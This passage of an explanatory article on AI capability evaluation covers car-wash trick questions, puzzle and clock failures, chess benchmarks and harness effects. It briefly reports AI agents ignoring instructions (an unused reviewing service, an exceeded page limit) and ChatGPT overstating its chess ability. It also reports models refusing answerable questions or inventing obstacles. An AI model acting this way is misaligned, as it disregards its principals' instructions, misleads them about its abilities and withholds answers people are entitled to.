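| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

The human figure is somewhat inflated, because the same people's ratings decided which questions stayed in the test. Even so, the table shows a different pattern from the car wash example. The strongest models rarely overlook an obstacle, and more often act as if there were one when there isn't. Claude Opus 4.6 would look perfect on a test of only the trick questions.

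Models still do poorly on questions like the car-wash one. When the user has to bring something along, the ten models chose correctly 73% of the time, against 92% to 100% for other kinds of obstacle. GPT-5.4 scored 47%. Asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average. Li and colleagues tested the versions available in July 2026, which excludes GPT-6 Astra and the other releases of that autumn. In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a later poll of 35 models, 22 still chose walking and 12 chose driving.

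### Knowledge that the model does not use

A model that can explain how a car wash works probably knows that the car must be there. *BrainBench* (2026), a collection of 100 brainteasers by Yuzhe Tang, includes a group of questions with unstated physical requirements, on which models averaged 40%. The paper attributes this to models failing to apply knowledge they have, because walking a short distance is the right advice in most similar-sounding questions.

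In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests based on plans that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or paying with a photograph of banknotes, and added numbers that could prompt a calculation. The best of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7, pointed out the problem and declined to go along with the plan in only 54.8% of cases. Models did worse on requests with more irrelevant numbers. Wu and colleagues kept the wordings that had fooled a strong model during development, so the results do not show how often models make these errors in everyday use.

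Some answers mentioned the problem and then carried out the calculation anyway. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, did this on 44% of the requests. When Wu and colleagues asked about the relevant fact in such cases without the misleading task, the models could often supply it. That is good evidence that a model can know a fact and still fail to use it. It tells us less about answers that never mentioned the problem, since the models might have lacked the knowledge.

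Models have long been distracted by numbers. The word problem about Oliver's undersized kiwis comes from *GSM-Symbolic* (2025), in which Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple rewrote school arithmetic problems. Changing only the numbers lowered the scores of all the models they tested. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that newer models still give irrelevant details too much weight.

### A puzzle solver that fails the easiest puzzles

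None of this explains how training produces such a weakness. That is hard to study in commercial models because outsiders don't know exactly what data they were trained on. The writer Aatish Bhatia (2026) avoided this problem by training a small model himself, as he explains in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*.

The 15 puzzle is a square tray with 15 numbered tiles and one gap. The player slides tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order. Bhatia wrote each game as a sentence in a language of 17 symbols, one for each tile, one for the gap, and a full stop. The first 16 symbols give the starting position, each later symbol names the tile that moves, and the full stop marks the end. He generated a million random starting positions, had an ordinary program solve them all, and trained a GPT, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, to predict the next symbol in these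 solutions.

The model solved 2,998 of 3,000 new random puzzles, and in 2,996 of them it made exactly the moves the teaching program would have made. It can't have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible positions and the training covered about 0.00001% of them.

Bhatia then gave the model a puzzle one move from the solution. It made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that could not move. It also failed on a puzzle that was already solved, where it only had to produce the full stop. It gave its wrong first moves a probability of more than 97%.

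Random positions are almost always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million training puzzles probably included none. Easy puzzles were therefore very unusual for this model, whereas people usually learn easy cases first and have trouble with hard ones.

The training data nevertheless included positions one move from the end, because every solution passes through one. But they appeared only at the end of long solutions that began from a scrambled board, and what the model learned about finishing a game did not carry over to boards that started nearly finished. A model that learns from successful solutions could have similar difficulty after making an odd mistake, because it would have to continue from a situation that no successful solution contains.

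This may not apply to chatbots. Bhatia's model learned a single task by imitation, whereas chatbots learn from far more varied text, and developers also train them by rewarding successful attempts. Still, the demonstration shows that a system can have a real and general skill, with no memorised answers, and fail the simplest cases. It is a plausible guess that the car-wash mistake has the same origin, since there is plenty of writing about walking short distances, but people rarely need to explain that a car wash requires a car.

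Chatbots had already shown a milder version of this pattern. In *Nature* in 2024, Lexin Zhou and colleagues reported testing several generations of models on tasks such as addition and anagrams, graded by how hard people find them. Newer and larger models got more answers right, but they still made mistakes at every level of difficulty, including the easiest. Two years later, the best models in *Humanity's First Exam* came close to making no mistakes at some level of difficulty, but still fell short.

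### Letters and clocks

Some questions are easy for us because of the form we receive them in. A person reading "strawberry" sees ten letters, but a language model receives two or three tokens, which contain no letters. To count the r's, the model must combine what it has learned about how each token is spelled. The difficulty mostly goes away if the model first writes the word out letter by letter, so a wrong count is weak evidence about its ability to reason.

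Reading analogue clocks is a more persistent problem. ClockBench tests models on pictures of 180 analogue clocks, some of which display impossible times. According to The Decoder, people got 89.1% right in the first round of testing, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got 13.3% and GPT-5 got 8.4%. Giving the models more time to reason hardly helped. A later table in ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* puts a Qwen model first with 39.4%. *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time* (Agarwal, 2026) reports, from Stanford University's AI Index, that the best result by April 2026 was 50.6%, for GPT-5.4, against 90.1% for people. Claude Opus 4.6 came last, although it had answered the car wash question correctly in all ten of Wunderlich's runs.

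Models get some easy questions wrong because they give a stock answer. In *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025), a study of how models read instruments, Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave the time as 10:10 for 73% of the pictures of real clocks, and GPT-5 did so for more than 20%. Few of the clocks showed that time. Watches in advertisements usually show 10:10, so it is probably common in the pictures that models train on.

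The blog post *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks* found a different cause by changing the length of the pointer. Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models read a dial almost perfectly when the pointer's tip touched the label. When the tip stopped short, and the models had to extend the line to the edge of the dial, accuracy fell sharply. This would explain trouble with the hour hand, which is short on most clocks. Nobody has reviewed the post, but its claim is easy to check because the same errors should appear on speedometers and pressure gauges.

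### When the test is at fault

A model can also fail because of the way researchers set or mark the test. The best-known dispute about this began in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave reasoning models puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least

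2ⁿ − 1

moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. A program checked every move.

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave AI models puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest Anthropic model they tested, was nearly perfect with five disks. The models' accuracy began to collapse at around seven or eight disks and soon reached zero. As the puzzles approached this point, the models also wrote out less reasoning, although they had room for much more. Putting the solution method in the prompt made no difference. In another puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present. The models mostly failed with only three pairs, which takes 11 crossings. The researchers concluded that such models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

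In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) replied within days that the tests were to blame. Six or more pairs cannot cross the river in a boat for three, so the models had received a zero on puzzles that have no solution. Lawsen also argued that the models had stopped writing out moves because the lists were too long. One model had written that the pattern continued and that it would stop to keep the answer short. When he asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models did very well. He says that he ran too few trials for firm statistics and that Claude Opus wrote most of the reply.

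Lawsen was right that the boat made some cases impossible, and the Apple researchers removed them. His argument about length is less convincing. He estimates that a move takes ten tokens, so the 255 moves needed for eight disks take about 2,550, and the models could write 64,000. Shojaee and colleagues point out that the models typically made their first illegal move after about 40 of those 255 moves. They also note that the solution to this puzzle probably appears many times in the training data, so a model that writes the program may be recalling it.

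In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the argument that models fail the Tower of Hanoi puzzle because the full answer is too long. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, but it still ran into trouble at about eight disks. Two copies working together did worse, and often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

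On the solvable river puzzles, by contrast, the model got as many as 100 pairs across in a boat for four. This task is simple because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others over, repeating the same two trips. The hardest cases were four or five pairs in a boat for three, where few sequences of crossings work. The number of moves was therefore a poor guide to how hard a puzzle was for the model.

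The finding that remains after the dispute is narrower than either the original headline or the first reply suggested. The reasoning models of 2025 lost track of long sequences of exact steps, even when each answer was short. Many people would also make mistakes if they had to dictate 255 moves, so this task is hardly easy in the way the car wash question is.

### What would remove each failure

Tools remove models' trouble with letters and most of their trouble with long lists of moves. Shojaee and colleagues did not allow tools, comparing this to a mathematics exam in which students must work by hand so the teacher can see whether they understand. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure understanding. But they also ask how a model that cannot follow steps reliably could write complex code, and the evidence is against them on this point. Models that fail to carry out a procedure by hand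 can still write a correct program for it, which a computer then executes without error.

Stating the hidden requirement in the car wash question improves some models' answers, but it doesn't help much in practice, because a user who thinks of adding that the car must be at the car wash has already answered the question. Li and colleagues compared a clause that stated the requirement with an irrelevant clause of the same length. Stating the requirement raised Llama 4 Scout's success rate by 16 percentage points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 12, while the strongest models gained little because they had rarely missed it.

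General instructions would be more useful, since a company could add them to every conversation. Wu and colleagues report that such short prompts greatly reduced the failures in their test. However, all of their requests were impossible, so a prompt that made a model question every request would also have scored well. Li and colleagues could check for this with their pairs. They tried three instructions, such as thinking step by step or listing the necessary conditions, on four models. Only one of the 12 combinations reliably improved selectivity, by about four points on a 100-point scale.

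An instruction that works in a test may stop working in a product. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that a reasoning template produced the right answer to the car-wash question every time in a ten-line prompt, but between 0% and 30% of the time in a 60-line prompt from a commercial product.

Misread clocks point to a gap in perception, which matters to anyone who wants a model to read factory gauges but is weak evidence about how well it reasons over text. The car wash and the 15 puzzle are better evidence of poor generalisation, because in both cases the model had what it needed and applied a pattern where it did not fit. Training on some nearly solved boards would probably fix Bhatia's model. He could see what was missing because he had made all the data and knew the difficulty of every possible position. The developers of a general chatbot have no list of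 every possible question and its difficulty, and they often learn about a gap only when a user posts the model's mistake.

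## Chess as a test of language models

Chess gives researchers many of the advantages Bhatia had with the 15 puzzle. The rules never change, so a short program can check whether a move is legal, and a chess engine, a program that analyses positions, can measure how good the move is. Engines also play better than any living person. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and Stockfish, a stronger engine, is now free to download. Models can train on millions of online games, but they can't play well from memory alone. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) cites an estimate of about 10⁴³ legal positions and notes that players often reach a new one after only a few moves.

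Sceptics consider it significant that language models are trained on more writing about chess than any person could read, yet still make moves that a beginner would know are illegal. People who judge AI by its best results reply that nobody built these models to play chess, that their play has improved quickly, and that a model allowed to run Stockfish could beat a grandmaster. These claims can all be true because they describe different set-ups.

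### A checkmate that does not exist

In her private test for new models, the journalist Kelsey Piper posted a complicated position from the middle of a chess game with the words "mate in one", meaning a move that gives checkmate immediately. The position contained no such move. Piper explained the test by saying, "An AI that can't question its premises will always be limited." She revealed it in April 2025 because OpenAI's o4-mini-high had finally passed. *Question the Premise* (2025), a blog post that quotes her thread, reports that the model spent about seven minutes reasoning.

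To pass, a model needs some skill at chess, since it has to look at every check and see whether the king can escape. It also has to contradict the user, as with Wu and colleagues' impossible requests. A wrong answer could therefore come from weak chess or from reluctance to contradict the user. A right answer doesn't prove that the model examined the position, because a model that always denied there was a mate would also pass. Mixing in positions that do contain a mate in one would expose such a model, much as Li and colleagues' pairs of questions caught models that were merely cautious. Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025) found false denials of this kind in *ChessQA*, where GPT-5 sometimes declared that a chess question had no answer when it had one.

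o4-mini-high passed Piper's test but was not a dependable player. Karthik Tadepalli, a user of the forum LessWrong, played an ordinary game against it, and it allowed him a checkmate within six moves. When he asked about the mistake, its reply was that it had had no better move. *Personal evaluation of LLMs, through chess*, an account of games from the same month, reports that o4-mini played close to perfectly for 15 moves before it lost track of the position. By then its opponent, who was above the 90th percentile on the chess site Lichess, was losing ground. A single game is weak evidence that a model plays well or badly.

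### The Atari match

In June 2025 Robert Caruso, an engineer at the software company Citrix, set ChatGPT against Video Chess, a cartridge that Atari sold in 1979 for its 2600 games console. Video Chess looks only one or two moves ahead. Caruso ran it on its beginner setting in an emulator, a program that imitates the old console, and ChatGPT conceded after about 90 minutes. Hong describes the match in *An Atari game from 1979 “wrecked” ChatGPT in chess*, an article for IBM's online magazine. According to ChatGPT's own summary of a news report, which it wrote when Hong sent it the link, it had mixed up rooks and bishops and kept losing track of the board, even after Caruso reset it.

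Video Chess keeps an exact record of where the pieces are. ChatGPT apparently had only the conversation, and had to work out the position again at every turn. Chris Hay, an engineer at IBM, told Hong that ChatGPT would probably win if it could write code and had a notepad for keeping track of the game. Hay was guessing, but his prediction would be easy to test. Hong doesn't say which of ChatGPT's models played, so we can't conclude much from the match about the best models of 2025. The match does show that a model's claims about its own abilities can be unreliable, because ChatGPT had told Caruso that it would win easily.

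Newer models are not always better at chess. In 2023 the project page *chess llm* reported that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model that only continues text, could beat the page's author, a casual player. GPT-4, which was stronger at most things, could not finish a game without making a few illegal moves.

Two months after the Atari match, Google's data-science platform Kaggle held a chess tournament for leading language models. In *LLM chess*, the grandmaster Luke McShane (2025) calls the play woeful but notes that most games ended in checkmate rather than disqualification for illegal moves. The openings often made sense, presumably because the models had memorised them, and the serious errors came later. In the final, OpenAI's o3 gave away its queen on move 12. Its opponent, Grok 4, lost its queen six moves later and eventually resigned.

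### How hard is a chess puzzle?

Some of the puzzles that models fail are hard for nearly everyone. The research organisation Epoch AI made 100 such puzzles for the test described in *Chess Puzzles* (2025). Its software played six random moves for each side, let the chess engine Stockfish continue at a randomly chosen strength, and looked for positions where Stockfish had missed the only best move. It discarded most puzzles whose solution was an obvious capture. The model receives each position as a line of text in Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN), which describes the board row by row, with letters for pieces and digits for runs of empty squares. For example, 4k3 means four empty squares, the black king, and three more empty squares. The model can use up to a million tokens before it names a move.

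Epoch AI also gave samples of 20 puzzles to five people with ratings from 1700 (solid club level) to 2400 (master level). The two best, rated 2400 and 2035, each solved 75%. The other three solved 50%, 47% and 40%, although one of them was rated 2265. They typically spent two to seven minutes on each puzzle.

No leading model reached 40% when Epoch published the test in December 2025. By July 2026, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 64%, the highest score of 55 models. The puzzles given to the five human players were somewhat harder than the full set, and models score 5.4 percentage points lower on them on average. A rough correction puts GPT-5.6 Sol at about 59%, close to the players' combined score of 57 out of 99. The comparison is loose because the samples were small. A player who solves 15 of 20 puzzles, for example, could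 have a true success rate anywhere from about 53% to 89%. Epoch also revised the test in October 2026, and scores on the new version are not exactly comparable with the old ones. Still, the players missed many of their puzzles too, so a model that misses a third of the test has not failed an easy task.

Other collections are much easier. *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024) reports that GPT-4o solved 50.1% of its 1,000 puzzles in May 2024. Every leading model solved a smaller share of Epoch's puzzles a year and a half later, although GPT-4o was not a better player than those models. A percentage score on chess puzzles therefore means little unless we know who else can solve them.

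Wen and colleagues deal with this by grading their questions. ChessQA has 3,500 of them at five levels, which follow the order in which people usually learn the game:

- the rules, such as which moves are legal
- common patterns, such as one piece attacking two others
- short tactical puzzles
- judging which side is ahead, and by how much
- choosing the comment that best explains a move

GPT-5 did best of the 15 models tested without tools, scoring 79.3% overall when it could reason before answering and 44% when it could not. With reasoning, it got 97% of the questions about rules right but only 40% of those about who was ahead, where guessing among the five options would give 20%. A chess teacher would expect roughly the same of a pupil. The 3% it missed on rules is also less damning than it sounds, because some of these questions require a list of every legal move in a position, and a single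 omission makes the answer wrong.

### Giving the model a list of legal moves

Playing a whole game is a different challenge, because one lapse can lose it. In *LLM Chess*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) gave models the weakest opponent they could think of, a program that picks legal moves at random. On each turn, the model could ask for the board or a list of legal moves, or make a move. Each of the 44 models played 30 games. Those without special training in reasoning won 0.7% of their games on average and lost 71.9% because they failed to give a valid instruction or move. Reasoning models won 45.4% and lost 24.4% in this way. Only o3, at medium reasoning effort, won all 30 games.

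Kolasani and colleagues then varied two small reasoning models' access to the list of legal moves, counting a draw as half a win. Grok 3 Mini scored 61.7% when it could ask for the list, 36.7% when it could not get one, and 68.3% when the list was always in the prompt. o4-mini scored 73.3%, 86.7% and 93.3% in the same three conditions. The list clearly helped Grok 3 Mini. o4-mini did better with no list than when it had to ask for one, so part of its trouble may have been with handling the extra action, although a gap equal to four wins in 30 games could be luck.

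ChessBench, another set of tests, has a measure for illegal moves called coherence:

coherence = share of moves that are legal × share of games with no illegal move

*ChessBench* (2026), a summary of the results on a York University website, reports that GPT-5.4 had the highest coherence score, 0.915, and that Claude Fable 5 scored 0.764. These scores imply that at most 8.5% of GPT-5.4's games and 23.6% of Claude Fable 5's contained an illegal move. The summary also reports that giving Claude Opus a list of legal moves raised its share of legal moves from 8% to 73%. Anthropic's chatbot Claude wrote the summary, which omits the version of Opus and how much reasoning it used, so the figures need checking against ChessBench's own tables.

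If the last figure is right, more than a quarter of Opus's moves were illegal even though the prompt listed the legal ones. Trouble understanding the board position is a poor explanation for these errors, because the model only had to copy a move from the list.

### One position, four set-ups

Set-ups differ so much that one model can have several very different ratings. Chess players use the Elo system, in which the expected score of a player rated R against an opponent rated Q is

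E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Q − R)/400))

ChessBench rates Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 1149, according to the York summary. In April 2026, Doroshenko (2026) listed the same model in *AI Benchmark Digest* at 1869 on a leaderboard for reasoning models. Doroshenko also gives its rating on the LLM Chess leaderboard as 1511. On a single scale, a player rated 1869 would expect to score about 98% against one rated 1149. The three scales are not interchangeable, so the gap can't be taken literally, but it is clearly impossible to say how well Gemini plays chess without specifying the set-up.

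A tester could find out much more by giving one model the same position in four ways.

| What the model receives | What it still has to do | What a tester learns |
|---|---|---|
| A picture of the board | See the pieces, apply the rules, choose a move | Whether it can help someone who photographs a board |
| The position in FEN | Apply the rules, choose a move | Whether it can play from an exact description |
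| FEN and a list of legal moves | Choose a move | Whether it can tell good moves from bad ones |
| FEN and permission to run a chess engine | Use the engine and report the result | Whether it can get the right move for a user who has these tools |

If a model claims a checkmate when shown a picture of Piper's position but correctly finds none when given the FEN, it probably misread the picture. If it fails with the FEN but succeeds with a list of legal moves, its difficulty was in working out those moves. If it claims a checkmate even after an engine has found none, the problem is no longer chess, and the model is probably just going along with the user. The engine version therefore tests what Piper wanted to know with the least interference from chess skill, although it appears to give the model the most help.

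Standard chess notation marks any move that gives checkmate with a special sign, so writing the list in that notation would give the answer away. Showing only each move's starting and finishing squares avoids this.

A language model's chess score can depend on how the position is presented. When Wen and colleagues added a list of the pieces and their squares to the prompt, scores rose significantly, so some of the errors came from misreading FEN, the standard text notation for chess positions. In experiments by Kolasani and colleagues, o4-mini scored 73.3% with the board drawn in chess symbols and 95% with FEN, while Grok 3 Mini did about equally well with both. Switching to FEN raised o4-mini's score about as much as always including the list of legal moves in the prompt.

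### What an illegal move shows

Many people conclude from language models' illegal chess moves that the models have no internal model of the board, meaning no accurate record of where the pieces stand and how they can move. The best evidence for this view comes from Pleiss and colleagues, who asked models for a move in 500 positions of each of three kinds: openings that had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games, positions after ten random moves by each side, and boards with the pieces scattered at random. The table gives the share of illegal moves.

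| Position | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known opening | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| After random moves | 17.0% | 8.2% |
| Scattered pieces | 72.0% | 51.6% |

A bishop moves the same way in every position, so a player who had learned the rules should not break them much more often in unfamiliar positions. Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned by playing against itself, never broke them. Pleiss and colleagues infer that the models depend on patterns from familiar games. Chollet and Mitchell have this kind of failure in mind when they say that models do not generalise.

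The size of the effect is less certain. Pleiss and colleagues counted unreadable answers as illegal moves. These made up 14.4% of Claude's answers over all three kinds of position, and nearly half of its supposed illegal moves. Gemini gave almost no unreadable answers, so its results are better evidence. The general pattern also held when the researchers scored the moves in a second notation. The experiment had no human players, who would probably make illegal moves too if they had to answer at once from a line of FEN without seeing a board.

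Both models were also on their lowest reasoning settings. The researchers compared GPT-5 on minimal and moderate reasoning by measuring how much each move worsened the player's position, counting an illegal move as a loss of ten pawns. Moderate reasoning cut the average loss by 77% in the familiar openings and by 65% on scattered boards, where the model still played terribly, losing about three pawns a move. Pleiss and colleagues take the smaller percentage on scattered boards as a sign that reasoning mostly amplifies memory. But the absolute improvement was largest on those boards, where there was least to remember, which fits their interpretation badly.

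*A Harness for LLM Chess*, a post on Lichess, argues that models play terribly mostly because people prompt them badly, and describes software that gives them a memory and enforces legal moves. The project behind *LLM Chess* says on its leaderboard that the stronger reasoning models of 2025 largely stopped making the illegal moves that had ruined most games in 2024.

If a list of legal moves is enough to restore a model's play, the model had trouble deriving the moves from the position. It might have tracked the position incorrectly, or tracked it correctly but misapplied the rules. The ChessBench summary calls the result with Claude Opus decisive, but later concedes that it can't separate these two explanations. The summary also claims that weak play results from losing track of the board, but its own figures cast doubt on this. GPT-5.4 had the highest coherence but only the fourth-highest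 rating, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rating with a coherence of 0.810. *Beyond Accuracy* (Song, Wang and Cao, 2025) also suggests transforming a position in ways that should not affect the answer and checking whether the model's judgement stays the same.

Chess results don't settle how capable a model is at other things. Kolasani and colleagues found a moderate correlation between models' results at chess and on a difficult programming test, so chess results are some evidence of other abilities. But in the same list of scores, GPT-5.6 Sol had 64% on Epoch's chess puzzles and 83% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a collection of extremely hard mathematics problems, so its chess score would have been a very poor guide to its mathematical ability.

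Rising chess scores are open to a similar doubt, since a company could train a model specifically on chess. Epoch AI therefore runs a companion test, *Mystery Game Puzzles*, with 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game that it refuses to name. Improvement on both tests would be better evidence of a general advance than improvement at chess alone.

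## What a success under favourable conditions shows

A company that wants a language model to play better chess can train it on games, give it a list of legal moves or let it reason for longer. These are all forms of elicitation. A sceptic may think such help makes the system look more capable than it is. Someone who judges AI by its best results may reply that a test without help mostly measures how little effort the tester made. Both can be right, because the effect of help on a result ranges from very large to almost none, depending on the kind of help.

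### Choosing the model

The simplest step is to test a leading model, and academic researchers often skip it. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched OpenAlex, a database of scholarly work, for papers on language models from January 2022 to April 2026. Of the 112,303 records they found, 18,574 tested a named model on an applied task, in fields such as medicine, law or education. They placed the models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale of overall ability on which GPT-5 scores 150, and compared each with the highest-scoring model publicly available at the time of the test.

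The median gap across 12,668 papers was 10.45 points, about a third more than the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about four points a year. Most papers do not give the date of their tests, so the figure relies partly on estimated dates. Among the 746 papers that give a date and whose model is on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who record the date may also choose models more carefully, so this smaller figure may not be typical either, but it is a good reason to doubt the exact size of the larger one.

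Papers on old models would confuse readers less if they limited their conclusions to the models they tested. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" as a category. A hospital study of a small, cheap model without tools can then lead to a headline about what AI cannot diagnose. Of the full papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% reported whether that mode was on.

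None of this makes the findings false. Gringras and Salahshoor write, "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". They did not rerun any of the tests with a better model. Some failures, such as the trouble with analogue clocks, persist in better models.

### Instructions and reasoning time

Instructions help most when they supply what the model has overlooked, such as the need for the car at the car wash, and a few worked examples can make up for a lack of preparation. But agents seem to follow instructions less reliably over long jobs. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents six days to answer a research question. In trial runs the agents had settled on an approach too early, so the researchers told them to spend a minimum time exploring. One agent set aside 42 hours for exploration but committed to a method after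 five. The agents also exceeded the page limit, and in one of the two main runs the agent never used the paid reviewing service it had been told to use.

More reasoning time gave a clearer benefit. In trial runs with reasoning switched off, the agents skimmed the literature and wrote papers so poor that Kirgis and colleagues did not send them to reviewers. With reasoning on, the literature reviews impressed the experts, although the papers still failed. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that the gains typically level off as thinking time increases.

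### One model in two harnesses

The largest measured effect of a harness comes from ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions. Players must work out by experiment what each game requires. The score compares the number of actions they take with the number human players needed, so it is not simply the share of games solved. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the same model in two harnesses, at six levels of reasoning effort. The dollar figures are the cost of the whole run.

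| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and when the record grows too long, it condenses the older part, a step called compaction. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

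The effect of reasoning also depended on the harness. Going from low to maximum effort added 45 points in the Standard harness and less than one point in the Provider Adapter. Two testers who each used a different harness would have reached very different views of how much reasoning matters. The changes from one effort level to the next deserve some caution, since low effort scored worse than no reasoning in the Standard harness.

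OpenAI had found the same weakness two months earlier with an older model. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each move. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and switched on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize's own later runs support the same conclusion.

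A comparison between models is fair only if both use the same harness. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's score as 99.9%. Many reports, including TNW's by its own admission, compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement.

There is a decent case for either score. People remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so a harness that deletes a model's reasoning takes away something every human player had. But ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should manage under the Standard conditions, and only a shared, minimal interface allows a fair comparison between companies. The higher score better indicates what a customer can get from Astra, and the lower one how Astra compares with its rivals. ARC Prize takes neither as proof of general intelligence,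 because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

Other harnesses have made much less difference. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave their mathematical agent helpers, a lasting memory and an offline library of 476,000 papers, although neither the more elaborate agent nor the library had improved accuracy in an earlier test on other conjectures. Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to repair their harness after the trial runs. It made sweeping changes based on single examples, and none seemed to address the main problems. A good harness helps when the old one left out something the model needed, such as its own earlier reasoning, but is less likely to help when the model has everything it needs and uses it badly.

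### Many models and many attempts

Different models get different questions right, so a user who could always pick the right model would do better than any single model. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) estimate how much better in *The Capability Frontier*. They ran 21 models ten times on every question in 16 benchmarks covering programming, reasoning, medicine and other subjects.

Choosing the most suitable model for each question cut the error rate by 54% compared with the best single model on each benchmark. Taking ten answers from each of the 21 models, and counting a question as solved if any answer was correct, cut it by 82%. These figures average the percentage reductions on the 16 benchmarks, so a benchmark with few errors counts as much as one with many. Average accuracy rose from 82.4% to 88.8% with the first method and 95.2% with the second, removing about 36% and 73% of the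 average error.

The second result depends on a judge that recognises the correct answer every time and takes no effort to use. This may be nearly true for a program with thorough tests. A doctor with 210 answers to a dosage calculation has no such judge, and would have to do the calculation to know which answer to trust. The assumption can be very generous, as it is for GPQA Diamond, one of the benchmarks, which consists of science questions with four options. On such questions, 21 random guesses would include the right option 99.8% of the time. Even one answer from each of the 21 models was enough for a perfect score there.

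The extra attempts also raised the average cost per question from about 17 cents to $9.34, although Fowler and colleagues think a smarter procedure could cost far less. All the researchers list an affiliation with Martian, a company that works on choosing between models, so they have a professional interest in showing that the choice matters.

They do correct for a subtler error that would have made their results look better. Suppose 21 models each answer a yes-or-no question ten times by tossing a coin. On average, the luckiest will be right about 79% of the time, so it will look like a model that knows the answer. The same thing happens whenever a tester tries many set-ups and reports the best. Running the winning set-up on a fresh set of attempts would show how much of its score was due to luck.

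### Further training, and how the effects combine

Further training changes the model itself, and outsiders can do it freely only with models whose parameters are public. With other models, outsiders see the effect of further training in a new release, mixed with everything else the company changed. Companies can also hold abilities back. When Kirgis and colleagues looked for a stronger model to test, they found that Anthropic had deliberately limited what Claude Fable 5 can do in frontier AI research. A poor result from the public version in that field would therefore be weak evidence of what Anthropic can do with the model internally.

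It is tempting to multiply all these effects together. If nine separate shortcomings in a test each cost a system a tenth of its performance, the part that remains is

0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39

As an illustration, Gringras and Salahshoor multiply nine rough figures from published comparisons and arrive at about 12% of the best achievable performance. They warn that the effects are not independent and that four of the figures compare different models as well as different set-ups. Astra's results show why multiplying goes wrong, because in the Provider Adapter the amount of reasoning the model did hardly mattered.

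### An app in the App Store

The last kind of help removes obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. An agent that can do a job may still get stuck because a website requires proof that the visitor is human or a server has crashed. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue for a type of test that allows people to step in at such moments. The agent gets one long, messy job, usually in the real world, and evaluators read its records closely instead of relying on an overall score.

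They argue that benchmarks can both overstate and understate AI abilities. Any task that is precise enough for automatic marking is also precise enough for a company to train on, so scores can rise without any wider improvement. But a benchmark with hundreds of tasks has only a small budget for each, and a crashed server counts as a failure of the agent. Researchers need many tasks to estimate an agent's average performance, but a few well-funded attempts are more useful for finding out the best it can do. Those attempts can also give governments and companies warning of abilities that are still rare.

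For their first experiment, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to write a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They kept the programming easy because they wanted to test whether the agent could handle the certificates, privacy policy, forms and review. The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later, and it went on sale in the store.

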